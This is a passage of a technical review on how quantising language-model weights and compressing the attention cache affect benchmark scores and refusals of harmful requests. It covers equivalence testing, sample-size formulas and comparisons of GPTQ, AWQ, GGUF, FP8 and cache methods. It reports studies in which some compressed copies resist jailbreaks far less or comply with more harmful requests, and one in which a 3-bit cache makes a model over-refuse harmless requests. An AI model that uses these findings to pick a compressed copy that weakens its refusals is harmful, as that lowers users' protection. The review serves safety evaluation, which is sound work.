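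The first four rows are the best evidence in this table that a change did not affect task performance. Running the model again, switching software, using one chip and moving to A100s each flipped between 1.3 and 2.8 per cent of answers, because of the rounding differences already described. For all four, the interval rules out a loss of a fifth of a point or more. This is much stronger evidence than simply finding no loss, but it covers only one 8-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks.

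The rerun also gives a rough idea of how many flips are normal. Of its 331 flips, 328 were on MATH, where the model writes out a solution, and three were on IFEval, where it writes a reply. The other four benchmarks had none. A tester who reruns only a multiple-choice benchmark could therefore wrongly conclude that a setup is perfectly repeatable.

Compressing the attention cache to FP8 lowered the 8B model's score by 0.79 points, more than four standard errors. A rule that ignores losses under 2 points would have missed this. Counting flips would not have helped much, because FP8 weights caused almost as many (8.71 per cent, against 9.03 for the cache) with no loss. Kübler and colleagues criticise Dutta and colleagues for overlooking that a model can have many flips without a loss, and that flips also occur when nothing has been changed on purpose. The flip rate therefore has to be judged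 against a rerun of the unchanged model, and no fixed rate marks the point where a model is damaged.

The 4-bit copy of the 70B model fell from 57 to 18 per cent. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in vLLM, the program they used for the main runs, because the drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same copy in transformers. A user of that version of vLLM would still have received the bad answers. Testing a quantised file in one program therefore doesn't guarantee how it will perform in another.

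It is unclear whether the 8-bit integer weights reduced task performance. Their overall loss was only 0.11 points, and the pooled test detected no change. The other two tests flagged the copy, mainly because it lost 17 items on GPQA and gained 4. Flagging a copy when any one of three tests is positive can raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15 per cent. Kübler and colleagues applied this rule 17 times, so one false alarm would be no surprise. Testing the copy on new questions of the same kind would settle whether the loss is real.

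### Averages over several benchmarks

With a margin of 2 points, 14 of the 17 intervals show equivalence, including several for copies with a detected loss. With a margin of 1 point, 12 show equivalence. But these results are pooled, and nearly half of the items come from MMLU-Pro.

The 4-bit Mistral copy's pooled loss was 0.87 points, well within a 2-point margin, but its IFEval score fell from 63.96 to 58.41 per cent. It failed 64 prompts that the original had passed and passed 34 that the original had failed. The 90 per cent interval for the IFEval loss runs from 2.6 to 8.5 points. Someone who uses the model to follow detailed formatting instructions would get clearly worse results, even though the copy passed on average. A company that wants to claim unchanged performance on several kinds of task should set a margin for each and require the copy to pass every one. Because the copy must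 pass every test, no correction for multiple testing is needed, but each benchmark must have enough items for its own test.

Testers usually sample a reasoning model's replies and run each question several times. Counting each run as a new item would be wrong, because a copy that failed the same three questions in each of 100 identical runs would seem to have 300 losses. Kübler and colleagues average the runs for each question, then compare the averages with a permutation test. The test repeatedly swaps the two versions' scores on randomly chosen questions and counts how often the swapped data show a loss at least as large as the real one. The method also works for graded scores, such as a judge's mark out of 10.

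They used it on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, with 24 attempts at each question. An FP8 attention cache lowered the average score from 65.59 to 65.42 per cent, a difference well within chance. Cutting the model's maximum context length from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered the score to 58.63 per cent. This cut reduced performance more than any of the 8-bit changes in the table, even though it didn't change the weights or their precision.

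### What developers report

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their baselines from public records, covering models of 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median churn was 12.0 per cent, about five times the median net difference of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but 128 of those still contained flips. In the most extreme case, a 4-bit copy of a 7-billion-parameter model got 34 of 198 geography questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and got 34 others right that the original had missed.

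The factor of five depends on the size of the tests, so it is not a general property of compression. About three quarters of the comparisons cover a single MMLU subject, and an average subject has about 250 questions. With churn of 14 per cent, the typical level for MMLU, chance alone would move the score on 250 questions by a median of about 1.6 points even if the copy were as good as the original, so much of the net difference in this collection is probably noise. A larger test would have a smaller net difference and the same churn, which would make the ratio higher.

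This fits with how few of the comparisons could settle anything. Singh ran both kinds of test on each one, with a margin of 2 points:

| | Community copies of models from 2023 | One vendor's copies of Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median churn | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Shown to be equivalent | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Shown to differ | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The newer copies changed about a third as many answers, but more than three quarters of their evaluations still could show neither a difference nor equivalence. The collection covers only what people chose to publish, so it indicates the state of the evidence but can't be used to estimate how often quantisation does harm.

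Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, taken from research papers, model cards and software documentation. None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number that the developers had measured afterwards. None came with item-by-item results for the tasks in question, although three came with them for other tasks. Most of these claims may well be true. Of the 11 that gave enough information to check, ten were based on enough test items for a 2-point margin. But an outsider couldn't verify them, and the developers could have called almost any result negligible.

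### How many items a test needs

The number of items needed for an equivalence test depends on the churn and the margin. Singh uses this formula, which assumes that the true net difference is zero:

N = (1.6449 + 0.8416)² × churn / margin²

The 1.6449 comes from testing each side at the 5 per cent level. The 0.8416 is meant to give 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance that the test succeeds when the two versions are equally good. It does so for a non-inferiority test, but for the two-sided equivalence test that Singh describes, the power is only about 60 per cent.

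With Singh's number of items, the margin is 1.6449 + 0.8416 = 2.4865 standard errors wide on each side. To rule out a large loss, the measured loss has to be less than 0.8416 standard errors, and the chance of that is 80 per cent. But the copy also has to avoid appearing too much better, so any measured gain has to be below 0.8416 standard errors as well. The chance that the result falls between these two limits is 60 per cent. Limits of ±1.2816 are needed to raise it to 80 per cent, so the correct formula is:

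N = (1.6449 + 1.2816)² × churn / margin²

Singh explains the 1.6449 in an appendix but repeats the 0.8416 without adjusting it. When the true difference is zero, Lakens uses a larger value instead of 0.8416, as does Shieh (2016) in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*. Using the larger value requires about 1.39 times as many items.

The table applies both formulas, with a margin of 2 points, to the median churn that Singh found for several benchmarks. The last column gives the size of each full benchmark.

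| Benchmark | Median churn | Items for non-inferiority (Singh's figure) | Items for equivalence (corrected) | Items available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 2,998 | 14,042 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 1,319 |
| IFEval | 5.2% | 800 | 1,108 | 541 |
| BBH | 4.4% | 681 | 943 | 5,761 |
| MuSR | 3.4% | 519 | 719 | 756 |

The correction matters most for GSM8K, whose 1,319 problems are enough to show equivalence within 2 points by Singh's figure but not by the corrected one. IFEval is too small by either figure. The correction also affects one of the audited claims. The paper that introduced GPTQ tested 1,838 items, and Singh estimated that between 1,364 and 4,328 were needed, depending on the churn, so he did not decide whether it had tested enough. The corrected range starts at about 1,890, so 1,838 items are slightly too few even on the favourable assumption about churn.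 The other ten claims still have enough items.

GPQA is much harder than MMLU but needs only about a third as many items, because the compressed models in Singh's collection changed fewer of their answers on it. The margin has the largest effect, since halving it quadruples the number of items needed. With a margin of 1 point, MMLU would need almost 12,000.

These figures are minimums, because equivalence is harder to show when a change does some harm. If a copy really loses 1 point, it is only 1 point inside a 2-point margin, and showing equivalence on MMLU would take about 8,700 items instead of 3,000. The same arithmetic applies to refusals, where test sets are often much smaller.

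Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times, with a little random sampling, on a version of MMLU-Pro in which the model writes out its answers. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. Leaving those out nearly halved the work and kept 86 per cent of the flips that 4-bit weights caused. Dropping questions is sensible for finding losses but riskier for showing equivalence, because the tester must assume that the dropped questions are unaffected, and 356 of the 2,472 flips were among them.

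### Reporting the result

Singh proposes that anyone who claims a compressed model is equivalent to its original should do five things:

1. State a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the churn alongside the net difference.
4. Compare the number of items tested with the number required.
5. Release the results for each item.

The last takes up only a few megabytes for a few thousand items, and it lets other people run tests that the developers did not. Kübler and colleagues' detailed counts made it possible to check for equivalence in a study designed to find losses.

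The list should also include a null comparison, such as a rerun of the baseline, to show how often outputs ordinarily change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small models that make decisions in one step, cites similar work by Blagojevich and Sunderland. They report each effect of quantisation as the excess over the flips that come from restarting the model or changing its software or batch.

All other settings have to match. Singh left a 1.5-billion-parameter model unchanged but removed the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a chat. This flipped the results on 32 per cent of 200 GSM8K problems, slightly more than the average for ten 4-bit copies of the same model. A tester who used different prompt formats for the baseline and the quantised copy could easily have blamed quantisation for the difference in results.

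Even a careful test applies only to the copy tested. Singh used GPTQ and AWQ to make 4-bit copies of four models, guiding the rounding with five samples of text from the same source. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the choice of sample changed which method scored higher. For Llama-3.2-3B, five GPTQ copies that differed only in the sample used had MMLU scores up to 6.4 points apart, so one of them could pass an equivalence test that another would clearly fail.

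## If quantised weights leave refusals intact, are task scores intact too?

A quantised model that still refuses harmful requests often keeps its task scores too, but not reliably enough to skip the task tests. Most 8-bit copies keep both their refusals and their task scores. At 4 bits, some copies still refuse harmful requests but get noticeably worse at mathematics, while others seem to stay good at mathematics but refuse less reliably. The number of bits alone is a poor guide, because the rounding method also matters a great deal.

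### Choosing the rounded weights

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, works on small groups of weights. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, give the formula for a weight x stored in b bits:

Q(x) = round((x − min) / (max − min) × (2^b − 1))

Here min and max are the smallest and largest weights in the group. At 4 bits, the result is a whole number from 0 to 15. If a group's weights range from −0.30 to 0.45, the 15 steps are each 0.05 wide, and a weight of 0.16 becomes 0.15. Adding one outlier of 1.20 widens the steps to 0.10, and the same weight becomes 0.20. A single outlier can therefore increase the error for its whole group. At 8 bits there are 255 steps, each 17 times narrower, which is the main reason 8-bit quantisation does much less damage.

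GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a few at a time. After each rounding, it adjusts the remaining weights to keep the layer's output on sample text close to the original. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that multiply the largest intermediate results, since errors in those weights do the most harm. It scales them up before rounding to reduce their relative error, and scales the matching inputs down to compensate.

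GGUF is llama.cpp's file format. Its common "K" formats divide the weights into blocks of 16 or 32, choose a scale that fits each block well, and store the scales in a few bits too. They also mix precisions, so a file labelled Q4_K_M holds most weights in 4 bits and some of the more sensitive ones in 6.

None of these methods checks refusals or benchmark scores while rounding the weights. Sample text chosen to help with one kind of task can harm another. *UNICOMP* (2026), by von Rad, Cao and Geiger, compared two AWQ copies of Qwen-2.5-7B, one made with the default sample text and the other with mathematics and science questions. The second scored 54.67 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, against 79.55 per cent for the first, and was no better at school mathematics.

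### Refusals kept, task performance lower

Few studies have tested both refusals and performance on legitimate tasks in the same quantised models. Agnihotri et al. and von Rad et al. did, using ordinary task benchmarks. Kadadekar and Kaya also tested both, but their published measures of performance on legitimate tasks are indirect.

Agnihotri and colleagues made the 4-bit AWQ copy of Qwen3-4B described earlier, which kept its refusals but followed instructions less often. It fulfilled 33 of 300 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, compared with 44 for the baseline, and followed explicit instructions on 233 of 300 InFoBench prompts, compared with 250 for the baseline.

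The refusal result is fairly secure. The paper gives only overall rates, so the results can't be paired, but even the unpaired 90 per cent interval for the change in harmful fulfilment runs from a fall of 8.2 points to a rise of only 0.8, so the quantised copy would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point.

The loss on instructions is less certain, with a one-sided p-value of 0.04 from the same unpaired calculation. Pairing the results by prompt would probably strengthen the evidence, because a net loss of 17 is significant in a one-sided McNemar test unless more than about 93 of the 300 prompts flipped between success and failure. In Kübler and colleagues' test of a 4-bit Mistral model on instructions, 18 per cent flipped, which would give a p-value of about 0.02 here. On WildChat, a set of real users' requests, successes also fell, from 198 to 187 out of 300.

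One reason for doubt is that the 8-bit copy followed the instructions on only 241 prompts, a loss of nine, although 8-bit copies rarely lose much in other studies. Another is that Agnihotri and colleagues made 30 comparisons for this model, so a few should look bad by chance. The AWQ copy probably did get slightly worse, but this experiment alone is too weak to settle whether a model can keep its refusals and still lose task performance.

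Both results may also have the same cause. A quantised copy that carries out fewer instructions will probably carry out fewer harmful ones too, so a drop in the harmful requests it fulfils doesn't necessarily mean it detects them as well as before.

Von Rad and colleagues provide stronger evidence from tests of three quantised copies of Llama-3.1-8B, including one made with SmoothQuant, which stores both weights and activations in 8 bits. All figures are percentages, and higher is better. IFBench tests instruction-following.

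| Test | 16-bit | AWQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | SmoothQuant, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse requests refused | 86.97 | 87.14 | 88.67 | 87.31 |
| Jailbreaks resisted | 86.97 | 77.85 | 37.00 | 92.36 |
| XSTest (over-refusal) | 57.00 | 59.50 | 62.00 | 56.50 |
| MMLU | 61.38 | 61.22 | 61.36 | 58.80 |
| GSM8K | 76.80 | 73.31 | 71.57 | 73.11 |
| MATH-500 | 30.20 | 22.00 | 19.80 | 24.04 |
| IFBench | 28.33 | 28.33 | 25.33 | 27.33 |

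Both 4-bit copies refused misuse requests as often as the original, and neither did worse on XSTest. But the original solved 151 of the 500 MATH-500 problems, while the AWQ copy solved 110 and the GPTQ copy solved 99. Both drops have p-values below 0.002, even in an unpaired test. MMLU scores barely changed, so a company that tested only plain harmful requests and factual knowledge would have missed the drop in maths performance.

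Von Rad and colleagues use the term "knowledge bias" for this pattern, in which compressed models keep their factual recall but lose multi-step reasoning, multilingual ability and instruction-following. The size of the effect under quantisation depends on the model. With AWQ, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87 per cent of its baseline score on the reasoning tests and Qwen-2.5-7B kept 95 per cent, while both kept at least 99 per cent on the knowledge tests. The evidence that compression harms instruction-following comes mostly from other methods, such as removing weights. On IFBench, both AWQ copies matched their baselines exactly, and the GPTQ copies passed only eight or nine fewer prompts out of 300.

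One or more of the refusal figures may be wrong, because the same baseline of 86.97 appears for misuse requests, for jailbreaks, and again for Qwen's jailbreaks, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The jailbreak scores are also less reliable than the misuse scores, because the automatic classifier agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 jailbreak replies, compared with all 13 misuse replies. If the GPTQ copy's fall to 37 per cent is even roughly right, that copy kept its refusals only for plain requests.

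A better recipe can avoid much of the damage to mathematics. Kurtić and colleagues made a 4-bit GPTQ copy of the same Llama model, using higher-quality sample text and choosing the range for each group of weights more carefully. It scored 82.9 on GSM8K, against 82.8 for its baseline, and 14.8 against 15.7 on a set of the hardest MATH problems. Dan Alistarh, one of GPTQ's inventors, is a co-author, so the team was well placed to tune the method, and people who download a ready-made copy may get a worse one. Kurtić and colleagues did not test refusals, so their results don't show whether the same care preserves them.

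The largest task loss alongside mostly intact refusals comes from a copy that was probably faulty. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, also reduced Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with GPTQ. Its accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, fell from 76.5 to 34.7 per cent, while the model's other four quantised copies stayed within a point of the baseline. Its refusals in English changed much less:

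- On Do-Not-Answer, harmful replies rose from 6.1 to 6.7 per cent.
- On HEx-PHI, they rose from 9.7 to 11.0 per cent.
- On MultiJail, safe replies fell from 83.3 to 78.7 per cent.

Choosing the right option on SafetyBench is a legitimate task, even though SafetyBench isn't an ordinary task benchmark. Other GPTQ copies of this model did well on MMLU, so the fault must be specific to this copy or to how it received the questions. A company would want its checks to catch a fault like that, but English refusal tests would have shown only a slight sign of it.

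### When both break

The quantisation method can matter more than the number of bits. Agnihotri and colleagues made two 4-bit copies of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, one with AWQ and one in a plainer format they call INT4.

| Test | 16-bit | 8 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working code (HumanEval) | 41.46 | 40.85 | 38.41 | 9.15 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 42.56 | 39.94 | 38.83 | 23.24 |
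| School mathematics (MGSM) | 13.20 | 11.60 | 10.80 | 5.60 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 56.67 | 59.78 | 60.22 | 77.56 |
| Incoherent replies to harmful requests | 3.11 | 3.78 | 7.55 | 42 |

The INT4 copy clearly lost much of its task performance, but the effect on its refusals is less clear. Agnihotri and colleagues counted a reply as incoherent if more than 30 per cent of its three-word sequences were repeats. The last two figures for INT4 add up to almost 120 per cent, so at least 88 of the 450 replies must have been incoherent even though the judge counted them as fulfilling a harmful request. Without those 88, the fulfilment rate would be 58 per cent, about the same as the baseline, so it is unclear whether the copy had become any more useful to someone with harmful aims.

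Al Hakim and colleagues found a more extreme case in Gemma-7B quantised with SmoothQuant. The quantised model wrote only invalid or irrelevant text, yet the automatic classifiers marked all of its replies to two sets of harmful requests as harmful. The researchers left this model out of the rest of their analysis.

Models that perform badly on tasks can also look safe. Von Rad and colleagues removed half the weights from one copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which is a different kind of compression from quantisation. Its MMLU score fell from 61 to 28 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but its overall safety score was 99 per cent of the baseline's. The copy refused far fewer misuse requests, but gains on jailbreaks and XSTest made up for this in the overall score.

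### Text quality kept, refusals lost

A company that tests task performance but not refusals can miss a drop in refusals. Kadadekar tested six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters in GGUF formats from 8 bits down to 2, along with 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies at 4 bits. Of the 51 combinations of model and format, 45 were compared with a baseline. Nine of those 45 met the study's definition of hidden danger, in which quality holds steady or improves while refusals fall by at least 10 percentage points.

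| Model | Format | Text similarity (BERTScore) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3 bits | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2 bits | +2.39 | −12.27 |

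Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies are on this list. Two more, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality and refusals together.

These results don't show that task accuracy survived, because an answer can have a high BERTScore and still be wrong. The same is true of the study's other two quality measures, word overlap with a reference text and coherence. Each copy also answered questions from MMLU and from ARC, a set of school science problems, but the paper reports no scores for either.

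The largest refusal losses are far too big to be chance, but rounding may not be their only cause. The GGUF copies ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in other programs. The paper combines earlier GGUF runs with newer AWQ and GPTQ ones, and it doesn't make clear which program ran the baselines. If the baselines ran in Ollama, each AWQ or GPTQ comparison also changes the software and perhaps the prompt format, which can alter many answers. Text similarity also rose by more than 8 points when Llama-3.2-1B lost three quarters of its bits, which is suspicious because rounding errors rarely improve a model that much.

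The 4-bit GGUF results make this explanation more plausible. As scored by the judging model, Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate by at most 2.73 points across all six models, while the largest changes were 56.82 points for AWQ and 51.36 for GPTQ. The methods do round differently, but measuring how much of the gap comes from rounding would require a baseline run in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ copies.

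The scoring method matters less for the worst cases. The refusal losses in the table seem to come from keyword matching, which Kadadekar reports separately from the judge's labels. Labels from a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, matched the first's on 89.9 per cent of 11,470 items, and Kadadekar reports that using them left every hidden-danger copy in the same category. However, by the first judge's labels, no 3-bit copy changed by more than 8.18 points, so the 3-bit Llama copy would fall short of the 10-point threshold.

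Kadadekar also looked for a general relationship between quality and safety. For each of the 36 pairs of measures, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. This rules out a simple rule that works for all six models, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Mixed signs would normally be expected even if quality and safety were unrelated, because six independent correlations would then have only a 1 in 32 chance of all sharing the same sign.

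Von Rad and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how much of its performance a compressed model kept and how much of its safety. Only 6 of their 17 compressed models were quantised, and a sample this small can't rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

Agnihotri and colleagues' INT4 copy of Qwen3-4B is a better-matched example. It lost only three of 300 prompts on InFoBench, so it would have passed a check of explicit instructions. But it complied with 161 of 300 deceptive requests, compared with 128 for the baseline, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.003). On 426 SORRY-Bench prompts, scored by a judge trained for that benchmark, harmful fulfilment rose from 35.9 to 44.1 per cent. The copy's successes on WildChat also fell, from 198 to 173, so whether only its refusals seem to have got worse depends on which task benchmark one uses.

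### Looking at how a model refuses

Kadadekar noticed that copies with weaker refusals also worded their remaining refusals differently. Chat models often begin most of their refusals the same way. In the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

Kadadekar built a screening score from four features:

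- the share of refusals that use the most common opening
- the share of openings that are unique
- how evenly the refusals are spread over different openings
- the average length of a refusal

The score is a weighted sum of the changes in four features from the baseline, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Features that correlate better with lost refusals get more weight. With a cutoff of 0.10, the score put 23 of the 45 copies in a low-risk group and flagged all nine hidden-danger copies, plus a tenth that narrowly missed the definition. The share of unique openings alone flagged nine of those ten.

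This score is a promising warning sign but not yet a test to rely on. Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoff using the same copies the score was tested on, and recalculating the weights with one copy left out at a time doesn't fix that. With only ten cases to find, the true detection rate could be as low as 72 per cent. The practical benefit is also small, because collecting replies to harmful prompts to analyse is already most of the work of a refusal test. The score was not designed to predict task performance, so a low-risk result is no reason to skip the task tests.

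### Results at 8 bits

In Kadadekar's four comparisons with 8-bit GGUF copies, the refusal rate measured by the judge changed by at most 2.6 points. The scores of Agnihotri and colleagues' 8-bit copies changed by up to 4.3 points on individual free-writing tests, which is within the range expected from chance for tests of this size.

FP8 has the best record on tasks. Kurtić and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 models with both weights and activations stored in FP8. The average score on seven standard tests went from 74.06 to 73.55 for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 84.40 to 84.16 at 70 billion, and from 86.79 to 86.89 at 405 billion. Al Hakim and colleagues tested refusals on the 8-billion-parameter model. Their FP8 copy gave harmful replies to 9.67 per cent of HEx-PHI requests, the same as the baseline, and to 6.5 per cent of Do-Not-Answer requests, compared with 6.1 per cent for the baseline.

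These were separate copies, but Kurtić and colleagues' FP8 method uses simple rounding and no sample text, so copies made this way should be almost identical. This makes combining the two studies more reasonable than it would be for GPTQ. Together with Kaya's 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, they are fairly good evidence that ordinary 8-bit formats preserve both refusals and task performance in models of this size.

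The refusal part of that argument still relies on small tests. HEx-PHI has 300 requests, so an equivalence test with a 2-point margin would have an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence only if no more than about four labels flipped. A test of this size could easily miss a rise of 2 or 3 points in harmful replies.

Storing activations as 8-bit integers is riskier than storing weights as 8-bit integers, because a few activations can be 100 times larger than the average and stretch the range used for all the others. SmoothQuant reduces this problem by shifting part of the difficulty onto the weights. Kurtić and colleagues needed it to avoid a noticeable loss in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But SmoothQuant also broke Gemma-7B, and in von Rad and colleagues' results it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MATH-500 score by 6 points while leaving misuse refusals unchanged. An "8-bit" label is therefore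 not enough reason to approve a copy without task tests.

### Other languages

Tests in English can miss damage to both refusals and task performance. Al Hakim and colleagues tested refusals with MultiJail's harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. Von Rad and colleagues tested separate copies of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, on Global-MMLU-Lite, a translated set of exam questions. The figures are percentages.

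| Language | Safe replies: 16-bit | GPTQ | AWQ | Exam score: 16-bit | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.3 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 69.75 | 62.75 | 66.75 |
| Korean | 15.2 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 55.75 | 46.75 | 53.25 |
| Arabic | 31.9 | 15.3 | 24.7 | 53.00 | 42.00 | 50.75 |

GPTQ reduced both task scores and the share of safe replies more in Korean and Arabic than in English, while AWQ did so only for safe replies. At 16 bits, the model already answered most harmful requests in Korean and Arabic unsafely, so the small fall in points for Korean under GPTQ meant losing more than half of the remaining safe replies. Some of these may have become nonsense rather than harmful help, since Al Hakim and colleagues put unrelated replies in a separate category. Qwen-2.5-7B started from about 81 per cent safe replies in both languages and lost 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic under GPTQ, but almost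 nothing in English.

The languages that lose the most accuracy differ a lot between models. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) tested Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models with about 2 and 4 billion parameters in eight languages, using nf4, a 4-bit format that has unevenly spaced values and needs no sample text. On a translated version of MMLU-Pro, the larger Gemma lost 11.4 points in Arabic and 4.3 in English. The larger Qwen gained 0.2 points in English but lost 2.7 in Arabic and 7.0 in Swahili, so an English-only test would have missed these losses.

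Some of the lowest scores are hard to interpret. Before quantisation, the larger Qwen got only 3.6 per cent of the Hindi questions right, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten options. Soualhi found that quantised models with scores below chance were writing something other than an option letter. The 16-bit Qwen was probably doing this in Hindi too, so the test is a poor measure of its knowledge of Hindi or of the effect of rounding.

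Soualhi also suggests that quantisation damages a model's ability to translate a question internally before reasoning about it. The main example is Swahili, where the larger Qwen lost 11.65 points on translated common-sense questions but only 1 point on questions written in Swahili. Judging by the percentages, each set had only about 100 questions, and the model sampled its answers, so chance could explain much of this gap.

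Quantisation can also change the language a model works in while barely changing its accuracy. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, asked two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models to solve mathematics problems in eight languages, and checked whether their working was in the language requested. AutoRound, another 4-bit method, lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 0.80 points on average, less than GPTQ or AWQ did, but caused the largest drop in the share of working in the right language, 6.75 points. With OLMo-3-7B-Think, GPTQ lowered accuracy by 2.33 points and raised that share by 4.28 points. A company whose users read the model's working would have to test its language separately, since tests of accuracy and refusals don't measure it.

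### Long documents and bias

Quantised models kept most of their task performance on long documents in tests by Kurtić and colleagues. They used RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.8 at 16 bits, the same in both 8-bit formats, and 81.1 with 4-bit weights. The 70-billion-parameter model fell from 83.3 to 82.2 at 4 bits. These scores are averages over all the lengths, so the loss on the longest texts could be larger. The study doesn't show whether a quantised model still refuses a harmful request that arrives at the end of a long document.

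Results on social bias depend on whether the test measures accuracy or bias. BBQ is a set of questions about members of social groups, many of which can't be answered from the information given. Von Rad and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on BBQ fell from 79.2 to 76.1 per cent with AWQ, 72.9 with GPTQ and 56.8 with SmoothQuant. The test has more than 58,000 questions, so chance can't explain these losses. But Al Hakim and colleagues, who used a multilingual version of BBQ, found that the same model's bias score changed by less than 0.01 in every quantised copy they tested.

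The two results are compatible, because a bias score measures whether wrong answers favour stereotypes. If a quantised copy makes many more mistakes, but about as many go against stereotypes as favour them, its accuracy falls while its bias score stays near zero. Answers that flip between right and wrong can cancel out in a benchmark score in the same way. The copies and test sets also differed between the two results, so cancellation may not be the whole explanation.

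### Larger models

Quantisation usually reduces task scores less in larger models. Kurtić and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill reasoning models, with 20 samples for each question. With 4-bit weights, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept 93.5 per cent of its average score and the 70-billion-parameter model kept 98.3 per cent.

Larger models can still lose task performance when quantised, however. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, an AWQ copy of Qwen3-32B scored 55.7 per cent on GSM8K, down from 71.7 for the original. The original's score was itself oddly low, since the smaller Qwen3-14B scored 89.3 per cent, so the answer-marking or another setting may have been at fault. The same research group's refusal tests covered only Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and compressed versions of them, and neither Kadadekar nor Agnihotri and colleagues tested a model larger than 7 billion parameters. We therefore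 can't tell from these studies whether refusals become more robust with size at the same rate as task performance does.

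## Does compressing the attention cache spare refusals and tasks alike?

Compressing the attention cache can damage refusals and task performance to different degrees, just as quantising the weights can. With a 3-bit cache, for example, Llama-3.1-8B still refused harmful requests but also refused four times as many harmless ones. Few experiments have tested both refusals and ordinary tasks with the same cache settings, and most of those used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

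### Why the cache grows and how to shrink it

For every token, each layer of a model stores a key, which later tokens use to decide how much attention to pay to it, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. The cache's size in bytes is:

2 × requests × tokens × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 is for the key and the value. Heads are units within a layer that work in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so at 16 bits every token needs 128 KiB. A conversation of 131,072 tokens needs 16 GiB, about as much as the model's weights, and each additional user needs a separate cache. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues note in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* that the cache often takes up most of a chip's memory beyond 128,000 tokens.

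Quantisation keeps an entry for every token but stores it in fewer bits, which makes the entries slightly inaccurate. Merging blends some entries into others. Eviction deletes the entries that seem least important and leaves the rest accurate, but the model can't recover a deleted entry if a later question depends on it.

Outliers make rounding coarser in the cache, as they do in the weights, and in the cache they are concentrated in a few channels. A channel is one position in the list of numbers that makes up a key or value. Suppose one channel runs from 0 to 30 and another from 0 to 0.9. If they share a 4-bit scale, its steps are 2 wide, and every value in the smaller channel rounds to 0. With its own scale, the smaller channel would have steps of 0.06.

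### Refusals lost and refusals changed

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. They left the weights at 16 bits, rounded only the cache, and used the WildGuard classifier to label replies as refusals or compliance. Their main measure is the conditional flip rate:

requests refused at 16 bits but answered with the compressed cache / all requests refused at 16 bits

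With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B answered 50 of the 328 requests it had refused at baseline from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, for a conditional flip rate of 15.2 per cent. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was only 1.03 times the baseline's, so an operator monitoring it would have noticed almost no change.

Xu and colleagues describe this as the model losing 15.2 per cent of its refusals, which is misleading because the rate leaves out new refusals. Mistral's overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1 to 61.9 per cent, so it must also have started refusing about 44 requests. A one-sided McNemar test on 50 lost and 44 new refusals gives a p-value of about 0.3, which is weak evidence of a net loss. But the 90 per cent interval runs from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 4.2, which is too wide to show that refusals were preserved. Compressing the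 cache clearly changed which requests Mistral refused, but it may not have made the model more compliant overall.
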